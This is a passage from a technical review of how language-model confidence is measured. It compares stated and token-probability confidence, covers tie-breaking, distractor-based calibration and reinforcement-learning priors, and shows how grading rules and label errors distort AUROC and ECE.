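| Stated confidence, asking for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 |

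Agreement drops from first place to last because four samples allow very few distinct scores. Token confidence has almost no ties, so its AUARC stays the same.

The paper recommends stepwise interpolation, which seems right for comparing these methods. It is slightly too strict, because an operator could reject a random half of a tied group and reach an accuracy between those at two thresholds. Within the highest-scoring group, however, random rejection leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. Linear interpolation is most misleading there, because the line rises to 1.

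### Weighting the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried to break the ties by weighting digits by their probabilities, like the 0–9 method in the first section. For a two-digit number, their score is

10 × (mean of the tens digit) + (mean of the units digit)

Suppose the model writes 95, where the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The score is the expected value, 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. Another answer that the model also rated 95 could score 94.8. The method treats the two digits as independent because most services give the units digit's probabilities only for the tens digit the model actually wrote.

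This produced at least 630 distinct scores per dataset, compared with at most 12 for plain stated confidence. On SST-2, the operator who needed 98% accuracy now had to reject only 28.1% of the answers. Average AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed. Some of the AUARC gain may come from having fewer ties, since stepwise interpolation penalizes ties and even random tie-breaking would raise the area a little. Asking for two guesses gave a better AUROC (0.689) and a better ECE, and it required no access to probabilities.

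### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, looked for the missing information in the model's confidence in other answers. Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate distractors, which are plausible alternatives to its answer, and rate its confidence in each without seeing the others. If the model is highly confident in several answers that can't all be true, its confidence in any one of them deserves less trust.

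DiNCo divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in the answer and its distractors, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. This can separate answers that have the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives two answers a confidence of 0.9 each. For the first, it rates two distractors at 0.8 and 0.7, so the total is 2.4 and the adjusted confidence is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375. For the second, it rates two distractors at 0.05 each, so the total is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.9.

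Distractors sometimes repeat one another or agree with the answer, so a second model detects these distractors and gives them less weight. Finally, DiNCo averages the adjusted confidence with the agreement among repeated answers.

Among trivia answers to which Qwen3-8B had given a confidence of 1, DiNCo still ranked right answers above wrong ones, so there was usable information that the tied scores did not show. Its ECE was lower than the best competing method's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA. With ten calls to the model, DiNCo also did better than agreement alone with 100 calls, so the gain did not come only from the agreement half of its score. However, confidence in the Qwen3-8B example was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, and confidence written as a number might behave differently.

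### Confidence priors in reasoning models

Wang and colleagues use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of a model's stated confidence before it is trained on confidence. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones.

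Such a prior is hard to correct with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A model can't learn from a confidence value it never writes. For each value i, the paper shows that the push toward or away from it is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing the value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time but almost always states 0.95. With a Brier reward, 0.30 would be the best value to state. If the model writes 0.30 once in 1,000 responses, the push toward it is about 0.0004. If it writes 0.30 once in ten, the push is 0.038, about 90 times as large.

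After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B still didn't lower its confidence enough on hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. AUROC did not rise in the training curves, but it averaged 0.82 in the final tests on the mathematics benchmarks, up from 0.72 before training. The reward therefore improved how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more than the curves indicate.

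Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. Each response's target confidence was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's label, which was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a question with a success rate of 0.3, right responses had a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. Reinforcement learning from this starting point raised AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.86 and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086.

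Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, also found that training needs examples of low confidence. The confidence targets for Gemma 3 4B came from how many of ten sampled answers to each question were correct. The original plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. A second, exploratory attempt included the other questions, and AUROC rose to 0.77. The model then used almost only two values, 5% and 95%, each for about half of its answers. Having few distinct values therefore does little harm if right and wrong answers mostly get different ones. The training also lowered accuracy on trivia questions by 7.5 percentage points.

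### Why the values are round and high

One explanation is that models imitate how people write. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Dai and Wang found indirect evidence of such habits using a scale from 3 to 38. Only 19% of the integers on that scale are multiples of five, but 58% to 68% of reports were, depending on the model. Up to 21% of a model's reports were clearly outside the permitted range.

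A preference for round numbers learned from training text could explain why the stated values are round, but not why they are high, since 20 and 50 are round too. They may be high because people write "95% sure" more often than "20% sure". A direct test would compare models trained on text containing different expressions of confidence. Testing a model before fine-tuning is difficult, because the untuned Llama 3 8B did not state any confidence when Cacioli tried it in preparation for the saturation study.

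Preference training could raise stated confidence, because it trains models to produce responses that people rate highly, and people may prefer a confident tone. *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. Lee cites Xie and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence to reward-based training and find that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be better calibrated.

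Wang and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, although they rewarded correct answers instead of human preferences. Without any reward for confidence, further reinforcement learning changed the ECE of Qwen3-8B only slightly, lowering it from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics and raising it from 0.47 to 0.52 on other tasks. The model was already badly overconfident before that training, so the training can't be the main cause of its overconfidence.

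DiNCo is based on a third idea, suggestibility. When a model has little information about a topic, just seeing a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in that claim. It might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this on 1,000 trivia questions by adding up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten candidate answers to each, with less weight on duplicates. The total tended to be higher for questions the model had answered incorrectly, as suggestibility predicts. It was near 0 for some of those questions, so the model did not accept every suggestion. This is good evidence that suggestibility affects judgments about a claim in the prompt, but the test also used the probability of "Yes", so it doesn't show that suggestibility produces the written 95s.

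These explanations are compatible, but none of them accounts for stated confidence that is too low. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports an experiment in which stated confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after a user tried to persuade the model. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73, so the user's message improved how well stated confidence ranked the answers.

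## Comparing token and stated confidence on the same answers

Token confidence depends on wording and length, and stated confidence clusters at a few high values, so neither is obviously better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The early comparisons disagreed. One favored stated confidence, another favored token confidence, and a third favored agreement among repeated answers.

### Three early comparisons

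In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. Token probabilities weren't available for many chat models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer as a substitute. They compared this share with the probability the model stated with its answer.

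With the simplest prompt, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for sampling. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often lowered ECE further. On the science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

The results for ranking were much closer. Tian and colleagues measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, and stated confidence did better in only eight of the 15 comparisons. They didn't report AUROC.

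*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same sampling signal but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on five datasets, agreement among five samples had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the AUROCs were 0.927 and 0.548. Agreement also had the lower average ECE, at 0.187 compared with 0.250.

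The ECE result depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When GPT-3.5 listed several guesses with probabilities, as in the other study, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, slightly better than that of agreement. The AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.652, still below that of agreement. Xiong and colleagues also tested true token probabilities on the older GPT-3. The answer token's probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in nine of ten comparisons, but neither signal's AUROC exceeded 0.70.

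In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token confidence matched correctness more often than stated confidence did. Four models answered questions that people had typed into Google, and added "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. The researchers converted token confidence into the same two categories, using a threshold they tuned on a fifth of the questions, and counted how often each signal matched correctness. For Llama 2, token confidence matched 73% of the time and stated confidence 45%.

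When a model is usually wrong, this measure favors signals that mark most answers as uncertain. Llama 2 answered 30% of the questions correctly, so a constant signal that marked every answer as uncertain would have matched 70% of the time. The tuned threshold came close to this, marking 88% of the answers as uncertain. For the four models, token confidence beat the constant signal by 2 to 10 percentage points.

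We can also calculate an AUROC for each two-valued signal from the paper's error rates. The averages are 0.61 for token confidence and 0.60 for stated confidence. However, splitting token confidence into two categories discards most of its ranking. Without the split, token confidence had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did for three models (0.31 against 0.22 for Llama 2) and a lower one for Mistral. Token confidence was probably the better signal here, but by much less than the gap between 73% and 45% suggests.

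### The same models with opposite results

Larger studies have not settled the question. Bentegeac and colleagues asked nine models for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a single short reply. They measured token confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter. Both measures therefore applied to the same answer, and the model wrote no reasoning that could make the letter predictable.

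*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. Seven of the models appear in both studies. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | Medical exam, stated | Medical exam, token | MMLU-Pro, stated | MMLU-Pro, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
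| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | – | – |

On the medical questions, token confidence was clearly better than stated confidence for all nine models. In the violin plots, token confidence was often lower for wrong answers, while stated confidence stayed high.

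For Llama 3.1 70B, 96% of the answers above the best cutoff for token confidence were correct, and fewer than 10% of the model's wrong answers scored above that cutoff. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, 82% of the answers above it were correct, and 72% of the wrong answers scored above it. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each cutoff using the same answers they tested it on.

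Token confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence on medical exams in French and Chinese, although the smallest model's AUROC fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China. Token confidence had a smaller advantage in calibration. GPT-4o had a Brier score of 0.09 with token confidence and 0.10 with stated confidence, and for some of the larger models stated confidence had the lower calibration error.

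On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for six of the seven shared models and tied on the seventh. Almost all of this reversal comes from token confidence, whose average AUROC across the seven models fell from 0.77 to 0.56 between the two studies. The average for stated confidence rose only from 0.58 to 0.61.

The likely cause is the text that the researchers scored. Tao and colleagues had the models write a short explanation, a letter and a confidence, and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The letter is one token among many, and the others mostly reflect how predictable the wording was. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a milder effect when they scored the whole reply instead of the letter. The AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77, even though the reply was a fixed sentence with two blanks. The questions also differed between the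 studies, so the scored text may not explain all of the difference in their results. Scoring only the letter might not have made token confidence a good guide to correctness on MMLU-Pro either, because the explanation had often settled the answer before the model wrote the letter.

Whole-response scores did better when models reasoned at length. With the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode on, token confidence had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in six of eight models. This fits the earlier evidence that a long trace contains information missing from the final answer's probability, although trace length alone could have the same effect.

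Tao and colleagues also told the 80 models to hedge in words when unsure, and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how confident each response sounded. On average across the models, this rating was a better signal than token or stated confidence, with the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE. Part of its success has little to do with hedging. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that answered only a quarter of the questions correctly, reached an AUROC of 0.76 because the rater gave low scores to responses that ignored the instructions, and those were often wrong. The rater could also have lowered scores for mistakes in the explanations. The researchers checked the rater only on statements that nobody could verify, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car, so the check would not have revealed this.

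### One answer in several contexts

These studies differ in their models, questions and prompts all at once. Kim and Kang isolated one difference, the scoring context, which is the text placed before an answer when its token probabilities are read. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer four sets of short questions, for a total of 20 settings. Each model wrote a guess and a probability. They then changed only the scoring context and kept the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed.

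The bare context contains only the question and then the answer. The original context contains the full prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, and the answer follows the word "Guess:", where the model first wrote it. Moving from the bare to the original context raised the average AUROC of token confidence from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 settings. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both contexts, so for the same answers, token confidence scored lower than stated confidence in the bare context and higher in the original one.

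The AUROC gap between token and stated confidence changed by 0.189 on average, more than its average size in the bare context (0.145). The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with an average size of 0.304. Under each metric, the better signal switched in eight of the 20 settings, counting only switches where the 95% intervals support both rankings.

The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large increases in some settings offset large decreases in others. Mean token confidence was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one. If a model is right 70% of the time, the bare-context value is 0.55 too low and the original-context value is nearly perfect. If it is right 30% of the time, the bare-context value is 0.15 too low and the original-context value is 0.43 too high. Consistent with this, token confidence was better calibrated in the original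 context in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

### The instruction matters most

To find out which part of the prompt changes the ranking, Kim and Kang added its parts step by step.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, then "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
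| Request for only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for only a short guess. Asking for a probability raises token confidence but leaves the ranking almost unchanged. These effects depend somewhat on the order of the steps. When every reply starts with "Answer:", asking for a probability lowers AUROC by 0.033.

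A plausible explanation is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer is Saturn, but starts its reply directly with an answer only 10% of the time. "Saturn" then gets a probability of 0.09. On another question, the model is 50% sure of a wrong answer and starts directly with an answer 40% of the time, so the wrong answer gets 0.20 and ranks higher than the right one. Telling the model to write only the answer removes most of the full sentences, which moves the two scores toward 0.90 and 0.50.

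If this is right, the bare question is a weak baseline. Between the short-guess prompt and the full prompt, the AUROC gap changed by only 0.050 and the ECE gap by 0.113, and the intervals did not support any change in which signal was better. Reading token probabilities under any prompt that requests a short answer would probably give a similar ranking.

The original context has another advantage, because the model chose the answer there. To see how much this matters, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess prompt. Token confidence ranked these answers best in the prompt that had produced them, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the full prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

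The context effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was less consistent in the base versions of the five models, which were not trained as chat assistants. Their AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings, and many of their answers were excluded because they did not follow the requested format. In a multiple-choice version of the test, where even the simplest prompt asked for just a letter, the AUROC gap changed by 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed.

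### Why stricter grading changes one comparison and not the other

The default rule counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or a reference answer contained it. Kim and Kang also tried exact match, leaving out one dataset on which almost no answer matched exactly. Accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.387. The ECE gap between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the original context.

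The reason is which side of the accuracy each score lies on. Suppose that stated confidence is 0.90 for every answer and that accuracy falls from 0.49 to 0.39:

| | Error at accuracy 0.49 | Error at accuracy 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Token confidence in the bare context, 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Token confidence in the original context, 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

In the bare context, stricter grading makes stated confidence look worse and token confidence look better, so the gap between their errors grows from 0.07 to 0.27. In the original context, both scores are too high, so stricter grading raises both errors by 0.10 and the gap stays at 0.17. AUROC doesn't compare scores with accuracy, and the AUROC gap changes by about 0.03 in each context.

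### Confidence in supplied answers

To test what stated confidence responds to, Kim and Kang also placed an answer they had chosen after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. A correct answer got just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, usually another model's mistake on the same question. The correct answer scored lower in 22% of these pairs and the same in 46%. If a tie counts as half a win, the correct answer won 55% of the comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

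The models did give absurd answers low confidence, averaging 0.18 when the answer was the reference answer to a different question. The plausible wrong answers came from hard questions, which the tested models got right only 24% of the time. The margin in confidence between right and wrong answers could be wider on questions the models know well.

Wording affected the models' confidence more than correctness did. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative. When the researchers used the alternative as the correct answer, plausible wrong answers scored slightly higher than correct ones. The main form was usually the one the models would write, so familiarity may explain the difference.

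On questions they had got wrong, models also gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. The prompt didn't identify the answer's author, so this may reflect how plausible the model rates the answer rather than a preference for its own text.

These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.702 for the same models' stated confidence in their own answers, because confidence can predict correctness without depending on which answer was given. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation of 100,000 questions, each with a random difficulty and ten answers. All ten answers received the same confidence, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. These scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Much of the AUROC for stated confidence could likewise come from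 lower confidence on harder questions.

Xia and colleagues propose three additional tests for this reason. Confidence should stay the same when a prompt is reworded or an answer is rephrased, and should change when the answer's meaning changes. They found that common signals with good calibration or ranking often failed at least one test.

### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare the two signals:

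- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answers
- confirmation that token confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full scoring context, including where the answer begins
- the formula that combines the token probabilities
- the correctness rule and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE
- the method of estimating ECE, with its bins
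- intervals for the difference between the signals
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer

The second item rules out scoring the reference answer, the mismatch described in the first section. When a model is wrong, it puts most of its probability on its own answer, so the reference answer gets very little. In the original context, the reference answer had a mean token confidence of 0.46 when the model was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. The gap is large, but measuring it requires knowing the reference answer.

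No scoring context is neutral, so the right one depends on the intended use. A system that decides whether to give its own answer should measure token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer, and its operator should set the threshold in that same context. When Kim and Kang fitted isotonic regression in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a fit from the same context. This is a large loss, since the scores with same-context fits were below 0.20.

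The study covers short English answers from open models that wrote no reasoning. It graded answers by string matching instead of using human graders. It used one main prompt to ask for stated confidence, although a version with a 0–100 scale gave similar results. Commercial models and long answers might behave differently.

### Whether protocol explains the disagreement

Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier comparisons that used 15 methods in total. Nine methods obtained the probability signal with a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six with one that did. In four cases, the reviewers had to infer the type of prompt from the method. The protocols vary, but the review doesn't show that this caused the conflicting conclusions, because nobody reran the earlier studies with a common protocol.

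The scoring context can't explain some of these disagreements, since Tian and colleagues read no token probabilities. Their disagreement with Xiong and colleagues over ECE mostly disappears once both ask for several guesses. The two studies still differ on ranking, where one found a large advantage for agreement and the other found almost none. The tasks may explain this difference. Agreement did best on arithmetic, where different lines of reasoning can lead to many different wrong results, and the study that found almost no advantage didn't include arithmetic.

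Ni and colleagues and Bentegeac and colleagues both found results that favored token confidence, and both measured it in a helpful context. Ni and colleagues used a prompt that asked for an answer of a few words, and Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a letter. Kim and Kang also found that token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence in their original context. A bare question might have reversed the result from Ni and colleagues. It probably would not have reversed the medical result from Bentegeac and colleagues, because context mattered little for multiple-choice letters. The opposite result on MMLU-Pro seems to come from scoring the whole response, which is part of the protocol but not the context.

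The calibration results are harder to reconcile. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' simplest prompt and all three of their datasets, but stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, worse than token confidence in every context they report. By comparison, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA. The difference in models is a likely cause, since the smaller ones state high confidence in far more wrong answers. The grading also differed, as Tian and colleagues had GPT models judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, while Kim and Kang matched strings. When stated confidence is too high, a grader that accepts more of the same answers makes it look better calibrated.

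## How answers are sorted into correct and incorrect

A confidence study can mislead even when researchers measure confidence well, because the correctness labels may be wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six relied on human labels. The other 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of them checked those labels against human judgments.

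### One right answer under several rules

These are the main correctness rules:

- Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer, usually after the program strips capital letters and punctuation.
- Containment accepts an answer if a reference answer appears anywhere in it.
- Word overlap counts the words that the answer shares with the reference and accepts scores above a threshold.
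- Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, and accepts the answer if the two lists are similar enough.
- A grading model is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and gives a verdict.
- Human graders read the answer and decide for themselves.

ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Recall divides the length of that series by the number of words in the reference. F1 divides twice that length by the total number of words in both texts, so extra words in the answer lower the score.

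Suppose the question is "Who wrote Frankenstein?" and the reference is "Mary Shelley". One model gives the right answer in ten words: "The English writer Mary Shelley published Frankenstein anonymously in 1818." Another gives the wrong answer "Percy Shelley", who was her husband. The F1 scores are 2 × 2 / (10 + 2) = 0.33 for the right answer and 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50 for the wrong one. If a score equal to the threshold passes, the labels are:

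| Rule | Long right answer | "Percy Shelley" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | incorrect | incorrect |
| Containment | correct | incorrect |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | incorrect | correct |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | correct | correct |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | correct | incorrect |
| Human grader | correct | incorrect |

No F1 threshold labels both answers correctly, because the wrong one scores higher. Recall and containment do better here, but they would also accept "either Mary Shelley or Percy Shelley". Embedding similarity needs a threshold too. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that embedding similarity's agreement with human graders was highly sensitive to the threshold, and that the best threshold for threshold-based rules differed between datasets.

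Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often the rules misgrade answers. On 141 answers to short factual questions, exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones. On a second set of answers, from older chat and search systems, exact match rejected 82% of the right answers and containment rejected 28%. Three grading models that saw only the references had comparable error rates of 16% to 20%.

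Human graders also sometimes disagree. Ilia and Aziz had two people grade the same answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. Labels also depend on the graders' instructions. Santilli and colleagues told graders to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would produce a wrong label. Feng and colleagues had graders look up the facts without seeing the reference.

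### What random label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that a share a of the answers labeled correct are wrong, and a share b of those labeled incorrect are right. Suppose also that the errors are random, so mislabeled right answers have the same distribution of confidence as other right answers, and likewise for wrong ones. Let A be the true AUROC. If we draw one answer from each labeled group, there are four possibilities:

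| Labeled correct | Labeled incorrect | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| wrong | right | ab | 1 − A |
| right | right | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| wrong | wrong | a(1 − b) | ½ |

The observed AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the share of pairs. Subtracting ½ from every entry in that column removes the last two rows and leaves

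observed AUROC − ½ = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] × (A − ½) = (1 − a − b) × (A − ½)

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) derives the same scaling in a more general setting.

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and random errors flip 3% of the labels, 27 right answers are labeled "incorrect" and three wrong answers are labeled "correct". The incorrect group then has 97 + 27 = 124 answers, and b, the share of them that are right, is 27/124 = 0.218. The correct group has 876 answers, and a, the share of them that are wrong, is 3/876 = 0.003. The factor 1 − a − b is therefore 0.78, which lowers a true AUROC of 0.80 to a measured AUROC of 0.73.

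*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula with a single flip rate p, where the factor is 1 − 2p. This formula holds when half of the answers are correct, because a and b then both equal p. In the example above, it would predict an AUROC of 0.78, which greatly understates the drop caused by grading errors.

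The same 3% of flipped labels does more harm as models improve:

| Model accuracy | Share of "incorrect" answers that are right | Observed AUROC when the true value is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 37% | 0.69 |
| 98% | 60% | 0.62 |

As a model improves, it gives more right answers that can be mislabeled and makes fewer real errors, so mislabeled answers make up a larger share of the "incorrect" group. A researcher who tests successive models on one benchmark could therefore see AUROC fall even if the models' confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before. The two curves in a plot of confidence by correctness also overlap more. At 98% accuracy, 60% of the answers labeled "incorrect" are right and have the same confidence distribution as other right answers, so the curves overlap heavily however well confidence separates right answers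 from real errors.

Real error rates can be much higher than 3%. Feng and colleagues checked labels from EVOUNA, a public set of graded answers to factual questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were right and about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. If these errors were random, the factor would be 0.66, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.70.

A researcher who has estimated a and b from a hand-checked sample can reverse the formula by dividing the observed distance from ½ by 1 − a − b. Random errors leave the ranking of signals unchanged on average, since every signal moves toward ½ by the same factor. Neither the correction nor the unchanged ranking holds if the label errors depend on the confidence scores.

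### When the rule and the signal both depend on length

A grading rule can make an uninformative signal look useful. If half of 100 right answers and half of 100 wrong answers are short, and the rest are long, a signal that scores short answers high and long ones low has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness. If a word-overlap rule then rejects all the long right answers, 50 short answers are graded correct, and 50 short and 100 long answers are graded incorrect. An answer graded correct now scores higher than one graded incorrect in two thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest, so AUROC rises to 0.83. The increase occurs because the signal and the grading rule both penalize long answers, even when they are right.

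Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of uncertainty methods changed with the rule used to judge correctness, even when nothing else changed. They tested eight methods with seven rules, on answers from four models to four sets of questions. The models had to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which made many right answers longer than their references. The product of token probabilities, which falls with every extra token, was among the methods whose relative performance varied most. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty methods under word overlap and embedding similarity, but it ranked last when models graded the answers.

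To test which grading rules to trust, the researchers had four people grade each of 450 answers from one of the models. The human labels agreed best with two kinds of grading model: a large general-purpose model that followed a written prompt, and a small network trained to check whether two texts agree. ROUGE-L recall came next. These three rules also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently than the others did.

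A researcher can make a new method look better by choosing the grading rule that favors it. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this deliberately. When they averaged over several grading models, the probability of an answer's least likely token ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of their datasets. When they chose the most favorable rule for each dataset, it ranked in the top three on 50%. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. Because length reached 31% even with averaging, it may carry some real information about correctness, although the grading models could also share a preference for short answers.

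Ilia and Aziz compared human and automated labels using seven signals and 100 answers for each combination of model and question set. The table shows the best and worst signals under human labels for two models on TriviaQA. Good rules reproduced the human labels with an F1 above 0.7, and poor rules with an F1 below 0.3.

| Model and signal | Human labels | Good rules | Poor rules |
|---|---|---|---|
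| Llama 8B, stated confidence (best) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B, agreement among samples (worst) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 7B, agreement among samples (best) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 7B, entropy of samples (worst) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors misrepresent the most informative signals most. Random errors would explain part of this, because they move AUROC toward 0.5 and shift values farther from 0.5 by more points. But random errors could not raise an AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96, so the poor rules must have made errors that correlated with Qwen's entropy scores. Answer length is a plausible reason, because strict rules tend to accept only short answers, which also tend to have lower entropy scores.

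Even rules that agreed equally well with human labels could rank the signals differently. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend that researchers check whether a rule reproduces both the human labels and the AUROCs obtained with them. In their tests, fairly few human labels were enough to tell good rules from bad ones.

### Recalibration with faulty labels

Label errors can also lead an operator to choose the wrong confidence scores. In the pilot study by Feng and colleagues, two models answered factual questions and then stated their confidence. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit several recalibrations and then to choose the confidence scores with the best Brier score for each model and dataset. On 141 new answers, the chosen scores were better than the original stated confidence by 0.239 under exact-match labels but worse by 0.103 under human labels.

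When a correct answer is marked wrong, the lower confidence score gets the smaller squared error. One answer was correct but worded differently from the reference, so exact match marked it wrong. The model's stated confidence was 1.00, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.72. With the wrong label, the squared error is 1.00 for the original score and 0.52 for the recalibrated one. With the correct label, the errors are 0 and 0.08.

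With a threshold of 0.8, using the chosen scores instead of the original ones meant accepting 57 fewer right answers per 100 and rejecting only eight more wrong ones. In a second test on new questions, the loss was much smaller (0.017), and its 95% interval included zero. The size of the problem varies, but its direction is predictable when nearly all of a rule's errors are rejections of right answers.

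### The case for grading models, and hedged answers

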